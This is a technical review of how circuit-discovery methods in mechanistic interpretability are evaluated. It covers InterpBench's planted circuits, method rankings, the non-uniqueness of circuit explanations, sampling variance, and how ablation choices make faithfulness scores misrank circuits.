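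Converting the planted circuit from nodes to edges can also lose part of the computation. InterpBench's evaluation keeps the whole output of each circuit component, including any part that travels along an edge missing from the published list. In the small example, keeping H1 preserves anything it sends directly to the output, but keeping only the three listed edges removes that contribution. Geng and colleagues found that copying the listed edges can omit such contributions, so they kept every outgoing edge of each circuit component and then checked that the converted circuit gave the same outputs as the original under three kinds of ablation.

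### How the discovery methods ranked

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 original networks. ACDC works backwards from the output, removing each edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of all edges at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. EAP-IG averages gradients over several points between two inputs or activations to get a better estimate. The other two methods are versions of subnetwork probing (SP), one for nodes and one for edges, which learn what they can mask while preserving the output.

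ACDC did best overall by area under the edge curve. The table gives the p-value for the difference between ACDC and each other method, and the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from that method.

| Method | p-value | Chance that ACDC is higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 55.5% |
| SP on edges | 0.028 | 54.1% |
| SP on nodes | 0.0004 | 74.2% |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 91.0% |

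EAP clearly came last. ACDC's advantage over SP on edges is much less certain than its p-value suggests, because this was one of ten comparisons and the two methods' scores overlap almost completely. An earlier study, which relied mainly on circuits identified by hand, found that ACDC and SP on nodes performed about equally well. Their scores differed on the planted circuits, though part of the gap may come from converting nodes to edges.

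EAP's poor result may be partly due to the test. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded. Small gradients would hurt methods that depend on them, even methods that work well on ordinary networks, although they evidently didn't stop EAP-IG from working.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) reran the same five methods in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* and got a different ranking. They used 16 networks, 15 from the full InterpBench collection and one they trained themselves. For precision and recall, they limited each circuit to the number of edges in the planted one. The last column shows how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full network's, averaged over ten circuit sizes; lower is better.

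| Method | Median area | Median precision | Median recall | Mean gap in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| SP on edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| SP on nodes | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

ACDC and EAP-IG still lead, but EAP has moved from a clear last place to a close third. The choice of networks may explain this change, since the full collection includes those trained with the revised loss. When ACDC could return only as many edges as the planted circuit had, it typically missed over 40% of the true edges, so an area of nearly 0.98 does not mean the problem is almost solved.

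The last column shows the same gap between fit and recovery as in symbolic regression. SP on edges reproduced the networks' behaviour almost as well as ACDC but was much worse at finding the planted edges. EAP found more of those edges than SP but reproduced the behaviour worst of all. SP has an advantage in reproducing behaviour because it is trained to preserve it.

Even the order of the top two depends on how the tester draws the curve. The areas above use all the thresholds that Tan and colleagues tried. When they used ten fixed circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, EAP-IG came first and ACDC's median fell below 0.946. Fixed sizes treat all methods alike but suit small graphs poorly, because 0.1% of 262 edges is less than one edge.

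Tan and colleagues also found that InterpBench is much less varied than its size suggests. They excluded 48 of its networks because their circuits, as InterpBench scores them, were identical to those of eight others, and one more because its released version was defective. Many of the tasks apply a single function, such as a square or a cosine, to each number, and Tracr compiles any such function into one MLP. An average over all of InterpBench therefore counts a few simple circuits many times. The original Feynman problems also contained duplicates.

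Keeping test circuits distinct from training circuits matters more now that tools can learn from planted circuits. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on planted circuits to predict the edges of new ones, and it reached a median area under the curve of about 0.945. They excluded circuits related to the training circuits from the test set, since otherwise the network could have scored well by repeating a circuit it had seen.

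### Are these networks realistic?

A network trained to follow a program may be unlike one that learned its own solution. Gupta and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their networks are at least more like ordinary networks than Tracr's are.

InterpBench first compares the distributions of the networks' weights. For the task of computing the fraction of x tokens, it compares an ordinarily trained network with the SIIT network and the compiled one, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The SIIT network scored 0.16 and the compiled one 6.87. The SIIT network therefore lacks the most obvious peculiarity of compiled networks, that most of their weights are zero. But this is weak evidence about mechanisms, because randomly shuffling a network's weights would leave their distribution unchanged and destroy whatever the network computes.

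The second kind of evidence is more relevant. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC with different thresholds, replaced the components it rejected with their averages, and measured the networks' accuracy. Across thresholds, the accuracy of the SIIT networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with that of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's, though these averages cover only five tasks. Networks trained without the strictness loss did slightly better on both measures (0.12 and 0.86). Preventing components outside the circuit from affecting the computation may therefore make networks somewhat less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a conclusion.

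There is also some evidence that ordinary training can lead to the same kind of solution. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on tasks for which they had written RASP programs, and the networks occasionally learned the program's solution without being shown it.

The InterpBench networks are tiny, and each performs a single task. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels the role of each circuit component in 84 of them, for a total of 163 components, or about two per network. The networks based on Tracr also lack the normalisation layers that ordinary transformers have. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because the networks have too few features for a meaningful test.

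InterpBench also reports measurements on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which show how different an ordinary network can be from one with a planted circuit. The test swapped one component at a time to check the published IOI circuit. Swapping a component in the circuit changed the answer in 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for a component outside it, and some outside components had larger effects than some inside. These averages leave out the first MLP, which the original IOI study had not examined and which changed the answer 99.9% of the time. It is therefore doubtful that a published circuit can serve as the correct answer when testing a tool. But the small effects may also mean that GPT-2 spreads the computation over many components or has backups for them, which SIIT trains networks not to do.

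Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis because they presume that a tool that cannot find the circuit in such a simple network will not be reliable on a large one. This is reasonable, but the small gradients show that a tool can also fail because of how the networks were made. We also need separate evidence to know whether a high score carries over to ordinary language models.

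## Networks with more than one valid circuit

Comparing a tool's answer with one reference circuit is fair only if no other circuit explains the network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively.

### Every circuit in an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways, starting from a circuit or from a formula.

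In the search that started from circuits, the researchers took each set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output, deleted the rest of the network, and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so without error. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate. A label is valid if the neuron's activations can be split into a range for 0 and a range for 1 that match the gate's output, given the labels of the neurons that feed it.

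Suppose a neuron carries the sum of the two inputs.

| Inputs | Sum | Divided between 0 and 1 | Divided between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate | | OR | AND |

XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false. If two neurons both carry the sum of the inputs, a researcher can label the left one OR and the right one AND, or the reverse, and the activations fit both labellings equally well. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 536 each.

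The other search started from formulas that combine AND, OR and NOT to compute XOR. Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 such formulas within their depth limit. For each formula, they assigned every intermediate step to a group of neurons and required the network to match the formula on every interchange intervention, or swap. Both formulas had assignments that passed, 159 in total, not counting any that another assignment extends. That is fewer than 45,543, but the result is more troubling because these explanations passed the same kind of test that researchers use to plant circuits.

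Larger networks had more valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained more networks on single logic gates and increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from formulas. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

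These totals include both trivial and important differences. A circuit counts twice if it also works with one harmless connection added, and a formula counts again if it fits a different group of neurons. But two different formulas passed every swap in the same network, and that result doesn't depend on how the totals are counted.

### A score that accepts one answer

Suppose a tester chose one of the 85 XOR circuits as the reference. A tool that returned one of the 85 at random would always give a circuit that works perfectly, but it would match the reference only 1.2% of the time. Under precision and recall, it would get partial credit for shared edges but still be penalised for every valid edge outside the reference. Equation benchmarks have a milder form of this problem when SymPy rejects a correct formula, because the tester can add the missing form to a list of accepted forms. Nobody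 can list all the valid circuits of a large network.

Planting a circuit should remove many alternative circuits, because the training behind InterpBench penalises any component outside the planted circuit that affects the output. The training does not determine how the computation works inside each attention head or MLP, so several interpretations of a planted component may still be valid.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation should account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. Preferring the smallest circuit is not enough, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that any realistic set of criteria will always leave exactly one explanation.

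A benchmark could also accept a whole class of explanations. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe a system through different quantities but predict the same experimental results. The benchmark would need a rule for deciding which explanations belong to the class.

A third option is to judge an explanation only by whether it helps predict or change what the network does. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute about interventions that may work by activating a dormant pathway that the network does not normally use. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still allow prediction and control. This answer suits an engineer who only wants to change an output, but not someone who wants to know whether the network will behave the same way on unfamiliar inputs, because that depends on the pathway it normally uses.

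### Comparing interpretations across networks

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a rule for the second approach. Under this rule, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The paper's method estimates whether two networks share an interpretation without requiring a description of that interpretation.

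The method needs several networks that work in the same way. Sun and Toneva produce them by altering components outside a network's circuit, which should leave its mechanism unchanged. Each comparison of two networks uses two variants of one and one variant of the other. Sun and Toneva measure how similar two variants' activations are by how well a linear transformation turns one set into the other. If the two networks work differently, variants of the same network should have more similar activations than variants of different networks. If they work in the same way, the pair from the same network should be more similar only about half the time.

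Each round makes two comparisons, one starting from each network. If the siblings are closer in s comparisons over n rounds, the score, called congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|.

It is 0 if the siblings are always closer (s = 2n) and 1 if they are closer half the time (s = n).

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on six RASP programs they wrote to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two use counting to detect duplicates. For each program, they produced 100 networks with the technique behind InterpBench. Networks that shared a program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the group of sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

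Sun and Toneva then applied the method to language models on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found different circuits for this task in two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. These results agree with the earlier studies but are not fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva used the published circuits to decide which components to alter.

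The definition of equivalent interpretations resembles equality between formulas, which must hold for every possible input. Testers cannot check every case, whether they compare formulas at random points or networks by congruity. A single point where two formulas clearly differ proves that they are not equal, but congruity is a statistical score, so no single case is enough to rule out equivalence. Equality is also transitive, meaning that if f equals g and g equals h, then f equals h. Equivalence under the definition is transitive too, but a rule such as "congruity above 0.5" may not be.

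The intermediate score for sorting programs suggests that whether two mechanisms are equivalent depends on the level of detail and on which interventions a tester allows. Sun and Toneva tie every interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction and argue that a definition without one leads to absurd results.

### When only the description changes

The circuits found in a network vary with the sample of prompts, as formulas found in noisy data vary with the sample, even though the network is fixed and adds no randomness. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) explain why in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. Patching a component has an exact effect on a given pair of prompts, but the effect differs from pair to pair. A circuit-discovery method averages the effects over a sample of pairs and keeps the components with the largest averages, so a small change in the averages from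 one sample to another can change the circuit.

Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.12, and each effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.30. In a sample of 100 prompts, each estimated average has a typical error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the weaker connection will rank above the stronger one in about a third of such samples.

Méloux and colleagues found that the exact effects in GPT-2 small varied widely between prompts, and that fast gradient-based methods added further errors. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reduced part of this error in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. EAP-IG, one of the methods tested on InterpBench, multiplies the total change in an activation by an average gradient. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies each small change by the gradient at that point. For example, an activation might rise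 from 0 to 1 during the first half of the steps, while the gradient is 2, and then stay at 1 while the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives it a score of 1, but CEAP recovers the true effect of 2. Circuits found with CEAP were at least as stable across samples as those found with EAP-IG, and often more stable.

Finding out whether such variation matters requires testing the circuits on each other's data. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a task in which the model must copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a sequence. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. For each condition, they ran ACDC on three fresh datasets in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

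In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same condition. Yet in every model, circuits were about as accurate on the other datasets from their condition as on their own, with the ratio of the two accuracies between 0.990 and 1.017.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, which could mean that rare and common words use different mechanisms. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges that appeared in only one condition's circuits to the edges shared by all. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, so the edges were almost equally useful across conditions.

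This result would mean little if the test could not detect real differences, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the network had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Before searching for circuits, they used ablation to confirm that the two rules relied on different components. The table compares these networks with the largest Pythia model. Overlap is the Jaccard index of the circuits' edges.

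| | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Gain elsewhere as a share of gain at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and common words | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |
| Copying and recall | 0.789 | 0.211 | −6% |

The test therefore separates two known mechanisms clearly. It cannot rule out differences inside a component or between word positions, because the circuits describe neither. It also does not explain why so many circuits work. The model may have several complete routes to the answer, or ACDC may be choosing between interchangeable edges along one route. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that only targeted ablation of several of the circuits could show that the redundancy is in the model.

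The ten small transformers differed only in their training seeds, and seven of them learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. In six of these seven, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall, and ablating the MLPs did the reverse. The seventh did not show this pattern, so it appears to have organised the same behaviour differently. Its seed probably changed the mechanism and not just the circuit that a tool reported, though this is only one network.

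### When the mechanism changes too

Changing a prompt's sentence template affects the circuit more than changing the words that fill the template. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups according to the template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost no shared edges between the groups.

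The copying experiment showed that low overlap alone is weak evidence of different mechanisms. But when Wu and colleagues used a circuit found on one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs on another, the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested transfer more systematically. They wrote variants of four tasks that changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the rule for finding the answer. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than the sampling noise. The table shows the results for 136 pairs of variants in three models.

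| Transfer | Pairs | Median overlap of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Works in both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| Works in one direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| Works in neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

The seven pairs in the last row are the best evidence for different mechanisms. The 86 pairs above them are ambiguous, because one variant's circuit may contain everything the other needs plus something more. Some of these failures were still large. In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then names the object in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect its results.

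The overlap column also shows that pairs transferring in both directions overlapped no more than pairs transferring in only one, so we can learn little from comparing edges.

A faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a single circuit.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
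|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The combined circuit is largely two circuits joined together, although it looks like one mechanism that serves both tasks. 15% of its edges appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the circuit for boxes. Rai and colleagues recommend first grouping prompts by which edges matter to them, then finding a circuit for each group.

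Sometimes the variation comes from how the score is calculated. Wu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness as |1 − C/F|, where F is how strongly the full model responds to a change in the prompt and C is how strongly the circuit does. If F is 0.01 and C is 0.11, unfaithfulness is 10, even though the two responses differ by only 0.10. On one sentence, the score was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 as more edges were added. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from sentences to which the full model barely responded, so these scores don't show that the circuit works very differently from the model.

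### Ablation, detail and ties

The ablation method can also create or remove an apparent difference. In the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues resampled the ablated signals and found that edges specific to one condition helped slightly more on that condition than on the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. When they set the signals to zero instead, the advantage was at most 1.2 points. They attribute the original advantage to resampling.

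This conclusion is too strong. Setting signals to zero reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to near chance, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. With average values instead of zeros, the specialised edges in the largest model added 14.1 points on their own condition and 9.3 on the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the advantage had disappeared. There may still be a small real difference between rare and common words.

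The level of detail matters more. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy was 12% with only the edges common to all conditions and about 97% with all the outputs of those edges' components. The same list of components can therefore look like a nearly complete mechanism or a nearly useless one, depending on whether all their outputs are included.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, give a more extreme example from transformers trained to choose the next step of a simple logical proof. They compared an ordinary network with one trained to have 75% of its weights at zero. They ranked the 1,024 attention heads by number of connections in each network's circuit and took the top ten. The two sets had an overlap of 0.666, which suggests that the networks use many of the same heads.

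But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by their position in the network. Both lists therefore tended to include the same heads, whether or not they mattered more than others with the same score. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. A different scoring method that produced no ties gave an overlap of 0.006, about the same as for two random sets of ten heads.

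Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, close to a random baseline of 0.155. The two networks may still solve proofs in a similar way. In an example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, both followed the same broad path from reading the relevant text to choosing the step, but used different components. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they break ties, what level they compare and how much overlap to expect by chance.

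### Unstated assumptions

A circuit can be the unique explanation only under assumptions that rule out other explanations. Economists call these identification assumptions, and normally state them when they claim that one thing causes another. Lin and Liu (2026) list three for patching experiments in *Position*: the chosen components include every causal pathway, patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest.

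Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four did not mention them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what would make that inference valid, and another three did so partially. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so these counts are not an estimate of how common the problem is.

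A follow-up with 30 papers and two coders also found no section on identification assumptions. This adds very little evidence, because the coders saw only the title, abstract and publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal such a section. They also agreed in only 57% of cases on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions. The case for disclosure therefore rests mainly on reasoning rather than on this evidence. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if that assumption failed. This would not make a circuit unique, but readers would know which alternatives the authors had ruled out by assumption.

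### Confidence intervals for interventions

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses the easier problem of sampling error. It proposes stating which prompts and interventions a score should represent, sampling from them, and reporting a confidence interval with the average. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard 95% interval after n tests extends √(ln(40)/(2n)) on either side of the average, so a margin of 0.05 requires 738 tests.

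This interval is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. A researcher who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good will claim success too often. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks. A version that takes advantage of low variation between scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in many of the experiments.

The choice of interventions still matters. Asiaee reduced a layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits from 512 units to 256, then swapped some of the remaining units' values between images in both the original and the reduced network. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both estimates can be accurate because they measure agreement under different interventions. An interval is therefore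 meaningful only if the interventions it covers are stated.

Asiaee acknowledges that the method does not solve the identification problem, and results from GPT-2 small illustrate this. Asiaee tested five IOI circuits with 3 to 13 attention heads each. The test copied each circuit's activations from a normal prompt into an altered one and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The averages ranged from 0.959 to 0.972, with margins of about 0.005 after 2,000 tests, so the five circuits would all pass a test that required an average of at least 0.95.

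## Faithfulness scores that prefer the worse circuit

When several circuits seem to explain a network, researchers usually keep the one with the highest faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues tested this choice by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. Often, the circuit with the higher score did not reproduce more of the network's answers on new prompts than the other circuit did, though the size of the problem depends heavily on the ablation method.

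### Two scores for each circuit

The study covers 14 tasks. Ten use InterpBench networks, which contain a planted circuit. The other four are IOI, completing Python documentation, completing acronyms, and Greater-Than. They use ordinarily trained transformers and circuits that earlier researchers had found. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year.

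Each circuit receives a faithfulness score F on 100 validation prompts. If p is the full network's probability for a possible output and q is the circuit's, then

F = −average of Σ p log(p/q),

where the sum runs over all outputs and the average over prompts. This is the KL divergence with its sign reversed, so a perfect circuit scores 0 and all others score less. Geng and colleagues calculated F in three ways, replacing the signals outside the circuit with resampled values, averages or zeros.

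The second score, Q, is the share of the circuit's answers on 100 other prompts that match the full network's answers, including its mistakes. Q always uses resampling, with signals from three other prompts in turn, whichever method F uses. For Greater-Than, Q measures only how often the circuit names a later year, not how often it matches the full network.

A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F. Suppose a network has to choose between "Mary" and "John" on each of two prompts. The table shows the probability of "Mary". For simplicity, both scores use the same prompts.

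| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | F | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.52 | 0.98 | | |
| Circuit A | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.112 | 100% |
| Circuit B | 0.48 | 0.97 | −0.003 | 50% |

Circuit B's probabilities are much closer to the network's, but it answers "John" on the first prompt. A researcher who relied on F would choose B, but one who relied on Q would choose A.

### Reversals with and without a search

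Geng and colleagues first made circuits without a discovery method, by swapping some components of each reference circuit for the same number from outside it. They swapped from one component up to 75% of the circuit, and made 30 random versions at each level. When they scored these circuits with resampling, F misranked 4.4–7.8% of the pairs in the four ordinary tasks and 0.7–16.3% in the planted networks.

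On Greater-Than, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, which is about as bad as random guessing. But zeros did better than averages in comparisons between the published IOI circuit and its edited versions, where F misranked 3.9% of pairs with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

They then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and subnetwork probing on edges (SP) 30 times each per task, and cut every resulting circuit to the size of the reference circuit. On the four ordinary tasks with resampling, F misranked 15.9% of the pairs from EAP, 24.4% from EAP-IG, 20.6% from ACDC and 13.2% from SP.

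In one InterpBench network, Geng and colleagues replaced 75% of the planted circuit's edges in 30 different ways. The resulting circuits agreed with the full network on about 11% of answers, compared with 99.9% for the planted circuit. With zeros, all 30 still had a higher F than the planted circuit.

With zero ablation, F misranked the circuits in 539 of the 1,769 comparisons between planted and edited circuits across the ten planted networks. In 364 of these, the two circuits' agreement with the network differed by at least five percentage points. Every planted circuit agreed with its network at least 97.3% of the time, so no edited circuit could have been five points better, and F must have ranked the worse, edited circuit higher in all 364. With resampling, F misranked the circuits in only 50 of the comparisons, and their agreement differed by less than five points in each.

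InterpBench is an unusually hard test for zero ablation, because its training lets components outside the circuit contribute constants. These results are therefore a strong argument against using zero ablation on such networks, but a much weaker one against resampling.

### Small reversals and large losses

A misranking rate counts a difference of one answer the same as a difference of half the answers. The next table separates small differences from large ones for the four ordinary tasks, using the counts from Geng and colleagues. The loss is the difference in Q between the two circuits in a misranked pair.

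| Circuits | Ablation in F | Pairs misranked | Median loss (points) | Pairs misranked with a loss of at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | resampling | 5.7% | 1.00 | 0.7% |
| Edited | averages | 15.5% | 3.00 | 5.9% |
| Edited | zeros | 32.1% | 14.11 | 21.0% |
| From discovery methods | resampling | 18.0% | 0.67 | 0.7% |
| From discovery methods | averages | 27.6% | 1.00 | 2.6% |
| From discovery methods | zeros | 41.2% | 1.67 | 9.5% |

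With resampling, the rate is three times as high for discovered circuits as for edited ones, but the share of large losses is the same. This is probably because circuits from the same discovery method tend to perform similarly, which produces many near-ties.

The median loss of 0.67 points is also at the limit of what the test can measure. On most of these tasks, Q is based on 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. A new sample of prompts could easily reverse it. Even an ideal faithfulness score would appear to misrank some pairs, because Q would sometimes rank the worse circuit higher.

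In the planted networks, the discovery methods' circuits produced 1,310 misrankings with resampling, and only two involved a loss of five points or more. The headline range of 13.2–24.4% is therefore mainly a reason not to read much into small differences in faithfulness. The losses with zeros are much more serious, since a researcher could end up with a circuit that misses a large part of the behaviour.

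### How ablation affects the circuit itself

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablation is supposed to remove everything outside the circuit, but components inside the circuit normally receive signals from those outside it. Ablation changes these signals, so the remaining components no longer work under their usual conditions, and this may disrupt one circuit more than another.

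This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that a network adds the outputs of two heads, H1 and H2. H1 multiplies the input x by a signal s from another component, and s is 1 on every prompt. H2 returns 0.3x. For x = 10, the full network returns 10 + 3 = 13. One circuit keeps only H1 and the other keeps only H2.

| Replacement for everything else | Circuit with H1 | Circuit with H2 |
|---|---|---|
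| Values from a run on x = 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Zeros | 0 | 3 |

H1 does most of the computation, and its circuit gets the higher faithfulness score under resampling. Zero ablation also removes s, so H1 outputs nothing and the circuit with H2 scores higher.

Resampling can instead give a retained head conflicting signals. On the IOI task, one signal might be about Mary and John, from the current prompt, and another about Anna and Tom, from a different prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this spoofing and distinguishes it from deletion, the loss of information that the ablated component normally supplies.

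To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced a component's output. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from zeros, averages or randomly resampled values must come from spoofing. For the median component in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as averages and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage these methods measured therefore came from the replacement values.

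*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) supports the same concern. It reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless if later components ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that the network does not normally use.

### Restoring the original signals

If context distortion causes misranking, restoring some of the original signals should correct it. Geng and colleagues tested this on 100 misranked pairs. For each pair, they restored the signals that a random set of components would normally receive from outside the circuit. They left both circuits otherwise unchanged and recalculated F for each.

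They tried ten sets of components at each of five levels, from 80% of the eligible components down to 5%. A set counted as a repair if it reversed the order of the two F scores on both the validation and test prompts. They found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs. For 60 of those pairs, restoring 5% was enough, and the first repair at that level typically restored the inputs of one component.

Geng and colleagues chose the 100 pairs from the discovery methods' circuits. They required a difference in Q of at least 0.5 points and kept only pairs that F misranked on both sets of prompts. They balanced the selection across tasks and ablation methods, and fixed it before they began restoring signals. The 96% figure therefore applies only to persistent misrankings.

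The test also allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and a reversal counted even if the new difference in F was tiny. At the 80% level, ten attempts were enough to repair 92 pairs. If attempts were independent, a 22% chance of success on each would produce about that many repairs. Two similar circuits might swap ranks that often under almost any disturbance.

One control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many became misranked. That could settle whether the repairs were chance reversals between near-identical circuits, but Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. Chance is a less likely explanation, though, for pairs whose circuits performed very differently. Twelve of the 100 pairs differed in Q by at least five points, one of them by 66, and the search repaired all 12.

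When a repair succeeds, the restored signal may be background that the circuit needs to work, like s in the example, or it may be a part of the mechanism that the circuit lacks. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored signals may supply information that the circuit would not compute on its own. In that case, the low faithfulness score would have been correct, because the circuit was incomplete.

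### Is the "worse" circuit really worse?

The argument relies on Q to decide which circuit is better, but Q has several weaknesses. In the first table, circuit B has the lower Q even though its probabilities are almost the same as the network's, and its answer differs only where the network's top answers were nearly tied. Someone who wanted to explain the network's computation could reasonably prefer B. F measures how close the whole distributions are, while Q counts matching answers, so the two would still sometimes disagree even if ablation distorted nothing.

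Q is also measured under ablation, using resampling, so it is bound to agree better with an F that uses resampling than with one that uses zeros. Part of the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore reflects disagreement between the two ablation methods. Resampling may be the better method, but it is not neutral. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found that, on prompts the network answered correctly, the published circuit for Python documentation matched the network 77.1% of the time with averages and 47.2% with resampling.

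The most important limitation is that Q measures behaviour, so it cannot show whether a circuit has the planted structure. In one InterpBench network, the planted circuit agreed with the full network on 97.8% of answers, while 30 circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG agreed on practically all. With zeros, F was higher for the planted circuit in all 30 comparisons. Geng and colleagues count these as 30 misrankings, although the planted circuit is the benchmark's ground truth.

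With zeros, F misranked 132 comparisons between planted circuits and EAP-IG's circuits, and in more than 100 of them it ranked the planted circuit higher. It also wrongly ranked the planted circuit higher in at least four of the 100 pairs in the restoration test, where a "repair" meant making F rank the other circuit higher.

Geng and colleagues claim only to show that faithfulness scores misrank circuits by behaviour, not by whether they are the true mechanism. Agreement on new prompts is a reasonable requirement for a recovered circuit, but it doesn't establish the mechanism, just as an accurate formula may not be the true one. The best evidence that faithfulness scores can favour the wrong mechanism is the 364 large losses against planted circuits, all of which involved zeros. In those cases, the rejected circuit was better in structure as well as behaviour.

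### When the ablation defines the circuit

Earlier work had found that faithfulness scores depend on the details of the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the test for the published IOI circuit, which the original study had found to recover 87% of the network's preference for the correct name. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the median recovery rose well above 100%. Replacing ablated activations with ones from another input gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.

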